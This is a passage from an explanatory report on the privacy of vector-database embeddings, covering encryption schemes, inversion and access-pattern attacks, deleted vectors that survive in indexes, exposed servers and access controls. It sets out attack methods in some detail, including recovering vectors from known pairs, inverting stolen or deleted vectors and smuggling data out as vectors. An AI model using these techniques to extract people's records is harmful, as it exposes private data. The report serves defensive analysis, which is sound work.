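Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that the key has to remain in the server's configuration, where an intruder can find it. This is true if the database server applies the rotation, but an owner who rotates vectors and queries on a separate machine can keep the key away from the database. The test therefore shows that it matters where the key is stored, more than it shows a weakness in the rotation itself.

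Even then, an attacker may not need known pairs, because methods such as mini-vec2vec can align two vector spaces from their shape alone. A rotated copy of a public encoder's space should be easier to align with the original than a different encoder's space, because rotation preserves the geometry exactly.

An older scheme, asymmetric scalar-product-preserving encryption (ASPE), treats stored vectors and queries differently. The owner chooses a secret invertible matrix M and encrypts a stored vector p as Mᵀp and a query q as M⁻¹q. The matrices cancel in the inner product:

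(Mᵀp)·(M⁻¹q) = p·q

The server can compare a query with a stored vector, but no longer gets the correct inner product of two stored vectors. This scheme also fails against an attacker who knows some of the stored texts. Someone who knows d linearly independent stored vectors can compute the inner product of each with an encrypted query, which gives d equations for the query's d numbers. After recovering enough queries, they can solve for the remaining stored vectors the same way, without finding M. The version for straight-line distances adds two numbers to each vector, so the attack needs d + 2 equations. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) proves that later variants, which also disguise the distances, are insecure against known texts too.

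Secret scaling, such as multiplying every vector by −2.6, is weaker still. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, count it as no defence, because normalising the vectors undoes it. For example, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−1.56, −2.08), and dividing that by its length gives (−0.6, −0.8), the original with its signs flipped.

### Distance-comparison-preserving encryption

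Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*, introduced a scheme that preserves the order of distances only approximately. Its name is usually shortened to DCPE. The core algorithm, Scale-And-Perturb, encrypts a vector e as

c = se + n

Here s is a secret scale and n is a perturbation that looks random without the key. If n is never longer than sβ/4, the perturbations on two vectors change the scaled distance between them by at most sβ/2. Encryption therefore preserves the order of any two distances that originally differed by more than β. A larger β hides more but causes more search errors.

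Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove that an attacker can't reliably tell real data from data in which a vector has been replaced, which rules out one form of membership inference. They also analyse how hard it is to recover a vector from its encryption, assuming the vectors are drawn independently from a multivariate normal distribution, and use this analysis to show protection against attacks that look for common values. Text embeddings cluster by subject, so they don't follow this distribution. The researchers propose normalising the data first to bring it closer to the assumption.

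An inverter can work from an approximate vector, so the results on added noise roughly indicate how well Scale-And-Perturb protects text. If the original vectors have length 1, the attacker can estimate s from the average length of the stolen vectors and divide them by it. This leaves noise of length up to β/4. With β = 1.6, the maximum is 0.4, about the length of normally distributed noise with λ = 0.014 in 768 dimensions. Wang and colleagues' denoising attack still reached a token F1 of 0.72 on GTR vectors with more noise than this (λ = 0.02). Scale-And-Perturb therefore seems to protect text little better than ordinary noise.

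According to IronCore Labs' *How It Works*, Cloaked AI scales and perturbs each vector, then also shuffles its entries in a secret order. Each data segment, such as a single customer's data, has its own secrets, which all its vectors share. The owner chooses how much to perturb the vectors to balance security against search accuracy.

The company also tested the product with the GPT-2 inverter of Li and colleagues. IronCore Labs' *Embedding attacks* reports that the encryption severely degraded the recovered information and that shuffling makes an inverter basically useless, but it gives no scores. The inverter had been trained only on unencrypted vectors, and an inverter that expects an encoder's entries in their usual order will fail when that order changes.

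Shuffling a vector's entries is a special kind of rotation, so an attacker can also work it out from known pairs. An attacker without pairs could compare each entry's average and spread across the stolen vectors with those from embeddings of public texts. The averages and spreads differ between entries, and each entry keeps its own when shuffling moves it. Whether this would identify enough positions to recover text is untested.

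The protection also depends on careful implementation. The open-source library Lib.rs' *SSAP* replaces the pseudorandom perturbation with a fixed secret direction, multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Two encryptions of the same text therefore differ only along that direction, so comparing them reveals it. The attacker can then discard that dimension and keep the other 767 free of noise. The proofs for the original algorithm don't apply to this version.

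### Learning the encryption from known pairs

In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested IronCore Labs' software and Trans-RAG against an attacker who has original vectors and their encrypted versions from the same segment, a group of documents with the same access rules. Both systems used a separate key for each segment. Trans-RAG combines a secret rotation with noise and a slight nonlinear distortion.

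The attacker used least squares to estimate the transformation from the known pairs. Nouyep and colleagues measured success by the overlap between the top ten search results from the estimated and true transformations. They counted the pairs needed to reach 80% overlap, using 3,500 medical texts and 300 queries.

| Protection | Numbers per vector | Pairs needed to undo it | Highest overlap reached | Pairs needed to forge queries |
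|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPE | 384 | 300 | 90% | 500 |
| DCPE | 768 | 300 | 92% | 1,000 |
| DCPE | 1,024 | 400 | 91% | 1,200 |
| Trans-RAG | 384 | 300 | 86% | 500 |
| Trans-RAG | 768 | 300 | 93% | 1,000 |
| Trans-RAG | 1,024 | 400 | 87% | 1,800 |

An attacker could therefore undo the encryption of 1,024-number vectors with 400 pairs, far fewer than the 1,024 that a full set of equations requires, because text embeddings vary mainly along a limited number of directions. For the largest encoder, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation, and the attacker needs to learn little about the rest. Least squares needed 300 pairs even for unprotected vectors, where there was no transformation to undo, so the encryption barely increased the data required.

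Forging a query means encrypting it without the key so that it retrieves another group's documents. Forging one took more pairs because the estimated query has to work against the group's real encrypted vectors.

Nouyep and colleagues assume that a user obtains the pairs by colluding with the hosting company, and they call this their most capable attacker. An insider who can read some documents might obtain them more easily. The experiment measured search results, not recovered text, so it doesn't show how many names or dates an inverter would get from the restored vectors. But vectors that reproduce about 90% of the original search results retain much of the text's meaning.

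Separate keys can also reveal which documents belong together. IronCore Labs recommends a different key for each segment, partly to make clusters harder to analyse. But Nouyep and colleagues clustered the encrypted vectors without using any known pairs, and the clusters matched the nine groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 for DCPE on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Text embeddings tend to lie around a common average, and each key moves that average to a different place. A hosting company could therefore see how many vectors each group has, even without knowing the group's name.

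### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with numbers it can't read. An additively homomorphic scheme supports adding encrypted numbers and multiplying them by unencrypted ones. That is enough to compute an inner product if either the query or the stored vector is unencrypted. *A Note on Efficient Privacy-Preserving Similarity Search for Encrypted Vectors* (Zhao, 2025) considers this case.

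In Paillier's scheme, a well-known example, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies the number inside it by k. The calculation below uses a public key of 15, which is far too small to be secure. All calculations on ciphertexts keep only the remainder after division by 15² = 225.

1. The owner encrypts the vector (2, 1) as 158 and 34. The encryption includes random values, so encrypting the same numbers again would give different results.
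2. The server receives the unencrypted query (3, 4) and computes 158³ × 34⁴. The remainder is 182.
3. The owner decrypts 182 with the private key and gets 10, which is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1.

The server has calculated the inner product without learning 2, 1 or 10. Real vectors contain fractions, so the owner must first scale and round them to whole numbers.

This kind of encryption can meet the same security definition as AES, since an attacker can't tell which of two vectors was encrypted. The server still learns the number of stored vectors and their dimensions. It can't read the scores, so someone with the key has to decrypt them before the results can be ranked. Fetching the top-ranked document then reveals to the server which one it was.

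A user who holds the key and receives exact inner products for 768 linearly independent queries can also solve for every stored vector. The owner therefore has to prevent users from seeing all the scores, for example by returning only the best matches.

With a 2,048-bit Paillier key, each ciphertext takes 512 bytes, so a vector of 768 numbers grows from 3 KB to about 393 KB if the owner encrypts each number separately. A million stored vectors would take 393 GB, and a million encrypted scores 512 MB. Systems can reduce these amounts by packing several numbers into each ciphertext or by choosing a small set of candidates before the encrypted calculation, but choosing the candidates on the server reveals roughly where the query lies.

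If both the query and the database are encrypted, the server also has to multiply encrypted numbers together. Fully homomorphic encryption allows this, but Zhao considers it impractical for large searches in real time. Earlier attempts with a related technique, inner-product encryption, were slow too. Cachet and co-authors (2022) needed four minutes to search a few hundred records with a version that let the server see the distances. A version that revealed only which records matched and which of those were equally distant from the query took 3.5 hours.

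### Splitting vectors and using secure hardware

Secret sharing divides a vector between two servers so that neither can read it. To store (3, 5), for example, the owner could give (100, −40) to one server and (−97, 45) to the other. For the query (2, 1), the first server computes 160 and the second −149. Their sum is 11, the correct inner product.

In a real system, the owner chooses the first share at random from a fixed range and uses arithmetic that wraps around at the end of that range. Each share alone is then random, and someone who holds only one learns nothing about the vector. This security doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem, so it holds even against unlimited computing power. But the two servers can recover every vector by combining their shares, and so can an intruder who breaks into both. Two machines under the same administrator therefore provide little protection.

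In this example both servers see the query. Other two-server systems hide the query instead of the database. One such system takes 10 to 20 seconds to search ten million vectors, with less than 10 MB of traffic. It protects the query as long as one of the servers is honest, but it does not stop someone from copying the stored vectors.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* criticises another two-server design, VeriANN, for its limited testing. VeriANN groups similar vectors into buckets and counts how often a record shares a bucket with the query, instead of calculating distances. Its developers compared its accuracy only with other counting methods, so the results don't show how often it finds the true nearest vectors.

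Secure hardware sets aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave, and decrypts the vectors only there. The owner of the vectors can check which program is running in the enclave before sending the key. Search inside the enclave can use ordinary arithmetic, which avoids most of the overhead of homomorphic encryption. A system combining secure hardware, homomorphic encryption and product quantisation has answered more than 50 queries per second on collections of about a million vectors, after less than two hours of preparation.

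The owner has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program in the enclave. The operating system outside the enclave may still detect which parts of memory or disk the program reads, and how long each search takes. In a graph index, the sequence of reads can reveal which vectors are neighbours. Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a system that decrypts the vectors and searches the graph on a processor inside the storage drive, so that the main computer never has access to the vectors or the keys.

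### What search results reveal

A server can learn about encrypted records by seeing which ones it returns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, an attack that uses the access pattern (the list of record identifiers returned for each query) and needs neither vectors nor distances. The identifiers can be meaningless numbers, as long as each record keeps the same one.

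Records on similar subjects tend to appear in the same results. SAGE measures the strength of the link between two records by dividing the number of queries that returned both by the number that returned at least one. If queries 1 and 2 returned record A, and queries 1, 2 and 3 returned record B, the strength is 2/3. The attacker builds a network of these links, spreads known labels from a few records to their neighbours, and combines the result with votes from labelled records in the same cluster.

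Zhang, He and colleagues tested SAGE on three text collections and one image collection. The attacker saw 2,000 queries, each returning 100 records, and knew the category of 1% of the records. The encrypted searches used Quiver, a database with DCPE, with β set to 1.6.

| Collection | Categories | Correct if always guessing the largest category | Correct with SAGE, no encryption | Correct with SAGE, DCPE | True top 100 found by DCPE search |
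|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 45.1% | 84.3% | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8% | 64.9% | 64.7% | 74.8% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 21 | 9.6% | 47.0% | 46.9% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 5.3% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 68.8% |

The encryption removed roughly a quarter or more of the correct search results but hardly affected the attack. The incorrect results were probably still close enough to the query to show which records were related. SAGE needed only 100 queries to reach 80.0% accuracy on the news articles.

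In a second version of SAGE, the attacker knows only the approximate size of each category. This version labelled 61.7% of the encrypted news articles correctly, but only 5.4% of the medical questions, which is worse than always guessing the largest category. Without labelled records, the attacker can find groups but often can't tell which subject each group covers.

SAGE recovers categories, not text, and needs a known list of categories. Still, learning that a patient's record is among the cancer records may be enough to cause harm. An attacker can also use SAGE to infer the subject of a user's question from the records returned.

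The same weakness affects any scheme that lets the server link results across queries. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* proves that its version of DCPE hides the order of distances between stored vectors. But records on the same subject will still appear together in search results, so SAGE could rebuild some of that structure over time.

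Changing the identifiers regularly might help. Zhang, He and colleagues simulated this by making it impossible to link records between batches of 50 to 500 queries. SAGE became much less accurate if the attacker could recognise the labelled records only in the first batch, but kept much of its accuracy if the attacker could do so in every batch. The simulation assumed that nothing else would identify a record, but a real server might recognise one by its unchanged ciphertext.

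### Hiding which records the server reads

Private information retrieval lets a user fetch a record without revealing which one. In a simple version with two servers, a user who wants record 3 sends the first server a random list of record numbers, such as 1, 3 and 4. The second server gets the same list with record 3 removed, or added if it wasn't there. Each server combines the records on its list with exclusive-or, an operation in which two copies of the same data cancel out. When the user combines the two replies the same way, records 1 and 4 cancel and only record 3 remains.

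Each server receives a random list, so neither learns anything about which record the user wants if they don't share their lists. However, each has to process about half the database for every request. The user also has to know which record to fetch, so a search system needs a private way to find the nearest vectors first. Private retrieval hides the request but doesn't encrypt the records, so the owner has to encrypt them separately.

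Oblivious storage hides repeated reads of encrypted data on a single server. A common design arranges the records in a binary tree. To read one, the user's software downloads every record on a path from the top of the tree to the bottom and assigns the requested record to a new random path. It then re-encrypts the downloaded records and writes them back. If the user requests the same record later, the software downloads an unrelated path.

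*Privacy-Preserving Approximate k-Nearest-Neighbors Search that Hides Access, Query and Volume Patterns* (Boldyreva and Tang, 2021) applies this idea to vectors. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket, and stores the encrypted buckets in an oblivious map, a form of oblivious storage with lookup by key. Its security model covers the stored data as well as which records a query reads, whether two queries are the same, and how many results each returns. SAGE needs to know which records a query reads, so it would not work against a system that hides this.

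This protection generates a lot of traffic. A tree for a million records has about 20 levels. With four 3 KB vectors at each level, reading one vector requires downloading about 245 KB and uploading the same amount. Chakraborttii and colleagues counted about 673 distance calculations per query in an HNSW index of only 1,000 vectors. Fetching that many vectors separately from the larger tree would take about 165 MB in each direction. The owner can reduce this traffic by keeping compressed vectors on the user's device and fetching only the most promising full vectors.

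Even a perfect oblivious search protects only the search. If the user then opens a document from ordinary storage, the server learns which one the search found. Preventing this requires fetching documents obliviously too, and fetching the same number each time if the number of results is sensitive. In a retrieval-augmented chatbot, the language model also needs the document in readable form, so if the same company hosts the database and the model, encrypting only the vectors won't keep the text secret from that company.

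### Shadow queries

Feng and colleagues avoid most of these drawbacks by replacing each document's vector with the vectors of ten "shadow queries", which are questions or phrases that someone might use to find the document. A language model writes the queries, and the owner embeds them and stores their vectors in random order. A separate table records which document each vector belongs to, so the owner's software can look up the document when a search finds one of its shadow queries.

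The attacker has the stored vectors and can query the encoder, but doesn't have the table. If the table were in the same database, a thief would get both. The method also requires ten times as many vectors. Its security has been tested but not proved.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on ten search collections, using GTR, the released vec2text inverter and documents cut to 32 tokens. They compared the method with noise of λ = 0.01. ROUGE-1, the overlap of single words, measures how much of the document an attacker recovered.

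| Collection | ROUGE-1, no defence | ROUGE-1, noise | ROUGE-1, shadow queries | ROUGE-1, shadow queries, adaptive attack | nDCG@10, no defence | nDCG@10, shadow queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.243 | 0.281 |
| Natural Questions | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.439 | 0.448 |
| HotpotQA | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.559 | 0.545 |
| ArguAna | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.412 | 0.337 |
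| Quora | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.915 | 0.852 |

Search quality stayed about the same on most collections. It fell most on ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument used to find a counterargument. These queries may not resemble the short shadow queries. With complete documents from SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, nDCG@10 rose from 0.592 to 0.649. Each search test used only 100 queries, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

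The low recovery scores do not show that the vectors are hard to invert. Vec2text tries to reconstruct a shadow query, but the test compares its output with the document. Across the ten collections, the shadow queries had an average ROUGE-1 of 0.28 with their documents, and Vec2text's output scored 0.27, so Vec2text may have reconstructed the shadow queries very well. The test does show that a single shadow query contains only part of its document.

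In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and has the same language model. They take one stored vector, find the nine most similar to it, invert all ten, and prompt the model to piece together the document. This raised the average ROUGE-1 from 0.27 to 0.34. That is still below the 0.40 for noise, but the attack on noise wasn't adaptive, and a denoiser would probably have recovered more.

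A stronger attack on shadow queries also seems possible. The inverter was trained on 32-token passages, but shadow queries are short, and it did worst on the short Quora questions even without a defence. An attacker could instead train an inverter on short questions. They could also group the vectors more accurately, since the nine nearest may come from other documents. A complete set of shadow queries contained 48% to 80% of the document's words, depending on the collection.

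A single shadow query can also reveal the most sensitive fact in a record. For the record "Anna Berg was admitted on 3 May", a useful shadow query would be "When was Anna Berg admitted?", which includes the patient's name. An attacker with a patient list could embed that question for each name and look for a close match. The owner could tell the language model to leave out names, but users would then have trouble finding the record by name.

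## Deployed databases: exposure, deletion and access control

Most inversion experiments assume the attacker already has the stolen vectors. A real attacker has to get them first, but internet scans have found many vector databases that anyone could read. Scans and incident reports show how owners expose their data, but rarely what attackers did with it.

### Open databases on the internet

By December 2024, a researcher at the security company Legit Security had found about 30 vector database servers that anyone could access without a password or key. According to Dark Reading's *Hundreds of LLM Servers Expose Corporate, Health & Other Online Data*, the servers held obviously sensitive information, including private email conversations. The researcher also looked at servers running Flowise, a tool for building applications on language models. Some contained unencrypted keys to other services,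 including the commercial vector database Pinecone. With such a key, an attacker could copy the contents of a database that required authentication.

UpGuard, another security company, surveyed 1,170 internet-facing servers running the open-source vector database Chroma and found that 406 of them (35%) exposed some data. Users can set up Chroma without authentication, which lets anonymous visitors read and change the data.

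The two scans covered different products, so they can't show whether exposure is growing. An open server may hold only test data, and finding one doesn't show that anyone has copied its contents.

Authentication can also fail because of a software flaw. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a critical vulnerability in Chroma's Python server, CVE-2026-45829. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) explains that the flaw lies in the order in which the server handles authentication and lets an outsider without a key run code on the machine. The attacker could then normally read every file the database can read, including the vectors and any text stored with them. The Chroma package has nearly 14 million downloads a month, but this figure doesn't measure how many vulnerable servers were open to the internet.

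### When a thief needs inversion

An attacker who finds the source text next to its vector can read it without inverting the vector. Turbopuffer's *Embedding*, the documentation for a commercial vector database, explains that the built-in embedding service always stores the source document with the vector. Customers can read and export both. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* describes vector databases as keeping human-readable metadata beside each embedding. NHIMG's *Vector database exposure is turning AI data stores into breach paths* also warns that these databases often hold the original text and can accumulate passwords, personal data and medical records. Inversion was therefore probably unnecessary for many of the open servers in the scans.

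Inversion adds risk when the vectors are easier to get than the text. A data owner may keep the documents on a separate system and give a hosting company only the vectors. A database may encrypt the text field but leave the vectors readable so it can search them. The owner may also delete a document without erasing its vector.

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes an engineer who can copy database backups but cannot take documents out of the company, because data loss prevention software scans files and network traffic for confidential text. The software does not recognise text in the form of vectors, so the engineer could take a backup out and invert it elsewhere.

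Keeping the text in a separate system still helps, because a thief who gets only the vectors must use inversion to recover the text, and inversion is much less accurate on long passages than on short ones. The benefit is much smaller for short records such as appointment reasons.

### Whether thieves have used inversion

Attackers do not appear to have used inversion in any well-documented theft. Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters* describes a breach in 2024 and 2025 in which attackers took vectors from a financial technology company's Pinecone database and recovered millions of clients' investment portfolios. The story is unverified, and the article names neither the company nor a source. The article also misreports the best-known research result, stating that vec2text recovered 92% of the text when it actually reproduced 92% of passages word for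 word.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a database may leave traces, but the attacker can invert the vectors later on their own machine. If the encoder is open, nobody else sees the queries. The provider of a commercial encoder sees the attacker's texts but cannot tell that they are guesses at a stolen record.

Details recovered by inversion look the same in a later fraud or leak as details that the thief read directly. Investigators who know that the database held the source text would have little reason to consider inversion. A company that regards vectors as harmless might not report that they were stolen.

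Public records are also poorly suited to finding such a case, because vulnerability databases mainly describe flaws in software rather than what thieves do with stolen data. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, used incident data for the first time in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP's data security group has proposed a structured database of leaks from AI systems, which might eventually make such cases easier to find.

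### Deleted records that stay in the index

A vector can remain in a database after its owner believes it has been deleted. Removing a node from an HNSW graph can break routes that other searches need, and repairing them takes time. Many systems therefore use soft deletion, which marks the record as deleted and hides it from search results but leaves its vector in the index file.

Chakraborttii and colleagues loaded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into each of three systems and tried to delete 500.

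| System | Result of the deletion | Evidence that the vectors remained |
|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB | Queries no longer returned the records, but the files stayed the same size | The researchers extracted all 500 vectors, nearly identical to the originals |
| FAISS, HNSW index | The index returned an error because it has no delete function | The researchers extracted all 5,000 vectors |
| Weaviate | Queries no longer returned the records, and the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB | Indirect, because the researchers could not extract vectors from the file format |

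The ChromaDB result is the clearest evidence of the problem, because the database confirmed a deletion without erasing the vectors. FAISS is a programming library, and developers can at least tell from its error message that the record is still there. The evidence for Weaviate is weaker, because its files may have grown as a result of recording deletions before removing the vectors.

Chakraborttii and colleagues acknowledge that some systems physically remove deleted records in later batches, but they still describe the threat as indefinite. That is true of an old backup but not necessarily of a live index. They did not measure how long deleted vectors survived in normal use, and they did not test Pinecone or Qdrant, another widely used vector database.

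### What the deleted vectors revealed

The researchers ran the released vec2text inverter for GTR on the deleted vectors without further training. The table shows what it recovered from 1,000 synthetic clinical records, many of which contained medical abbreviations.

| Detail | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Gender | 73.4% |
| Patient's first name | 65.0% |
| Patient's surname | 49.9% |
| Diagnosis | 28.0% |
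| Doctor's name | 6.2% |
| Drug | 3.4% |
| Date of birth or record number | 0% |

An inverter can produce common surnames by chance, so the researchers also ran theirs on 200 random vectors. Although 42% of the outputs contained a person's name, none contained a correct patient surname. The surnames recovered from the deleted records therefore came from the vectors. The gender result is less impressive because guessing would be right about half the time.

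On 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, the inverter recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places. These results are harder to interpret because Morris and colleagues trained the inverter on Wikipedia, possibly including some of the same articles. On the main set of Wikipedia extracts, ROUGE-L was low (0.207), probably because the extracts were up to 512 characters long, roughly four times the length of the passages used to train the inverter.

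The attack almost completely failed on real intensive-care notes, with a ROUGE-L below 0.01. Further training on medical texts, including notes from the same hospital collection, and a wider search raised the score to 0.232. A thief who keeps a copy of the index can try again with a better inverter, so the text may still be recovered after an attack fails.

Compression did not solve the problem either. The last column of the table includes only the part of each score above 0.073, the score for heavy noise.

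| Storage of the deleted vectors | ROUGE-L | Share of the advantage over noise that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.207 | 100% |
| 8 bits per number | 0.193 | 90% |
| Product quantisation | 0.162 | 66% |
| 1 bit per number | 0.123 | 37% |

These results challenge earlier tests in which quantisation seemed a strong defence. After product quantisation, an inverter not adapted to it still kept two-thirds of its advantage over noise. However, ROUGE-L doesn't measure how many names survived.

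A deleted vector can also identify someone without being turned back into text. In a test with face photographs, the researchers compared 158 deleted vectors with the vectors of other photographs still in the database and matched 99% to the right person. An attacker would need labelled photographs of the same people.

Deleted nodes remain in the graph, so searches still pass through them. Removing them from the graph made queries 4.3% faster in a test with 1,000 vectors, and Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest that an outsider could use this difference to tell whether the owner had really erased a record. But the difference was only 1.5 microseconds, which ordinary variation in network speed would usually hide.

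### Destroying a key to erase a record

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a remedy called epoch key rotation. When a user asks for deletion, the software encrypts that user's vectors with a secret key and then destroys the key. Without the key, no inverter can recover the text. The software creates a new key for the user's later data and signs a record of the deletion, which includes the time and identifiers for the old and new keys.

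The method took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, compared with 2.25 seconds to rebuild the index, and vec2text recovered nothing afterwards. However, the encrypted vectors stayed in the graph as random points, and recall@10 was 90.4% instead of 100%. To restore search quality, the owner would have to repair the graph or remove the encrypted vectors from time to time.

The comparison between key rotation and rebuilding the index is unfair. Chakraborttii and colleagues count a rebuild as a failure because a thief may have copied the index beforehand, but they acknowledge that a copy made before key rotation remains just as easy to invert. A thief who arrives after the deletion would not find the deleted vectors in an index rebuilt without them.

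In the published description, the vectors are encrypted when they are deleted. Overwriting them with random numbers would erase them equally well. Destroying a key would be much more useful if the owner had encrypted every stored copy from the beginning, because the old backups would then become unreadable too.

The key can also survive deletion. In SQLite, a common database for small applications, an ordinary delete command leaves the key recoverable from unused parts of the file. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend a separate hardware device for keys, or software that overwrites the memory. Their signed record proves that the owner reported a deletion, but other copies of the key or the vectors could still exist.

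The method also encrypts all of a user's vectors together, so it is better suited to deleting a whole account than to erasing a single document.

### Restricting access to the database

The main practical defence is to stop attackers from getting the vectors. Researchers have studied attacks more than defences in this area, so much of the advice on access control rests on professional judgement. In their survey of security in retrieval-augmented generation, Mu and colleagues classed 28.4% of the literature as work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading documents, compared with 14.9% on general defence frameworks and 10.4% on privacy protection.

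| Measure | Whom it stops | Who can get past it | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and a private network | Strangers scanning the internet | Someone inside the network with a stolen key | Scans of unprotected servers |
| A separate store for each customer | Other customers | Staff who administer all the stores | Judgement |
| Permission check before the search | Employees searching documents they may not read | Anyone who can copy the files | Judgement |
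| Responses without vectors or exact scores | Users trying to collect or calculate vectors | Anyone who can copy the files | Mathematics for scores, judgement for the rest |
| Limits on export and queries | Someone using a stolen key to copy everything quickly | A patient thief, or one who wants only a few records | Judgement |
| Query logs | Nobody directly, but they can expose misuse | Anyone who copies files from storage | Judgement |
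| Encrypted backups with an expiry date | Someone who finds an old copy | Someone who also has the key | Proof for the encryption, a test for the risk without it |

Orca Security's *Vector Database Security Risks* recommends enabling authentication first, calling it the most effective single step. It also advises owners never to connect the database directly to the public internet. Each measure still offers some protection if the other fails. A private network would have kept outsiders from reaching the Chroma flaw, and authentication limits what an intruder on that network can do.

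If a database separates customers only by a name on each row, and the application has one key for the whole database, a programming error can show one customer's records to another. Giving each customer a separate store with its own key limits the damage. It also stops a customer from collecting leaked pairs of text and vectors to attack other customers' data.

Checking permissions only after a search can also leak information. Suppose a hospital search tool finds the five nearest records and then removes any the user may not read. A nurse who searches for "Anna Berg was admitted on 3 May" and gets only four results can tell that one hidden record is close to that sentence. In a chatbot, a late check may let the hidden text reach the language model. If the database searches only the records the nurse may read, it avoids both problems.

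Most users need the matching documents, not their vectors, so the database owner can leave vectors out of ordinary query responses and give export rights only to the few accounts that need them. Returning exact similarity scores is also risky, because a user who collects enough of them for one record can calculate its vector. Returning ranked results without scores makes this harder, but the results can still reveal which encoder the database uses and which records are related.

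A limit on queries mainly protects against copying the whole database. If each search returns ten records, an attacker needs at least 100,000 searches to see a million. With a limit of one search per second, that takes about 28 hours, long enough for someone to notice. The limit does little to protect a particular patient's record, which an attacker might find with one well-chosen search.

Logs help only if the owner keeps them and somebody reads them. In Wanger's May 2026 comparison of products, Pinecone and Weaviate had full access logs, Qdrant and Milvus had logs that were off by default, and Chroma had none. Warning signs include bulk retrieval and requests from unfamiliar accounts. The logs may contain private questions, so they need the same protection as the database.

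Checking the vectors themselves is less reliable. Wanger tested whether an insider could hide confidential data inside the vectors of ordinary documents by slightly changing their values. Standard anomaly detectors often caught added noise and scaling, but did no better than guessing when the insider used small rotations. Wanger proposes a digital signature for each vector, which would reveal later changes but would not stop anyone from copying or inverting the original vectors.

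Backups need separate attention because the controls on the live database don't protect them. Chakraborttii and colleagues inverted deleted vectors from a backup as accurately as those from the live index. The owner can encrypt backups and set an expiry date for them. Expiry limits how long deleted records survive, but only if the owner also deletes any copies of the backups.

### OWASP's guidance

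OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists five risks: inversion, unauthorised access, leaks between customers, poisoned data and unwanted changes in a model's behaviour. It recommends fine-grained permissions, strict separation between groups of users, and detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. Its other recommendations concern the quality and origin of documents. Against inversion, it relies essentially on controlling who can reach the vectors, and doesn't recommend noise, quantisation or encrypted search.

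In August 2026, OWASP published the next edition of the list, which moved vector and embedding weaknesses from eighth place to ninth (OWASP, 2026; SC Media, *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*). The move doesn't show that attacks have become less common because, according to Invicti, votes by security practitioners determine three-quarters of the ranking and incident data only one-quarter.

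Invicti describes the new entry's scope as unchanged, while Versa Networks reports that OWASP expanded it to cover inversion and attacks on rerankers. The 2025 edition already included inversion, so Versa is wrong on at least that point. Cyber Security News reports that the new edition tells developers to check permissions before retrieval.

OWASP (2026) had already published a longer guide to data security in March. It covers 21 risks, with one entry on vector store security and another on inferring or reconstructing data. Each entry lists basic, stronger and advanced measures, so a small company can start with the basic ones.

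### Whether embeddings are personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account cost, time and the available technology. A vector can therefore be covered even if humans cannot read it.

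Vectors are most clearly personal data when their owner can link each one to a customer or patient through an identifier in the same row. Each vector is then information about a known person, whether or not anyone can invert it. It is less certain whether vectors are personal data for a hosting company that receives nothing else. Vec2text has recovered names from the vectors of short clinical notes, which is a strong reason to treat such vectors as personal data when their encoder is public. The case is weaker for vectors of long texts made with a private encoder, and vectors of a product manual would normally not be personal data. The general test for personal data seems to lead to these conclusions, but they are not rulings by a court or a data-protection authority.

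If a vector is personal data, the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR can cover it as well as the source text. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that soft deletion may breach this right and the rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. In their ChromaDB tests, the vectors remained after the database had stopped returning the records. Whether a delay before physical removal is lawful would depend on its length and the reason for it. A database owner who answers an erasure request should therefore find out when the database physically removes deleted vectors and when the last backup containing them expires.
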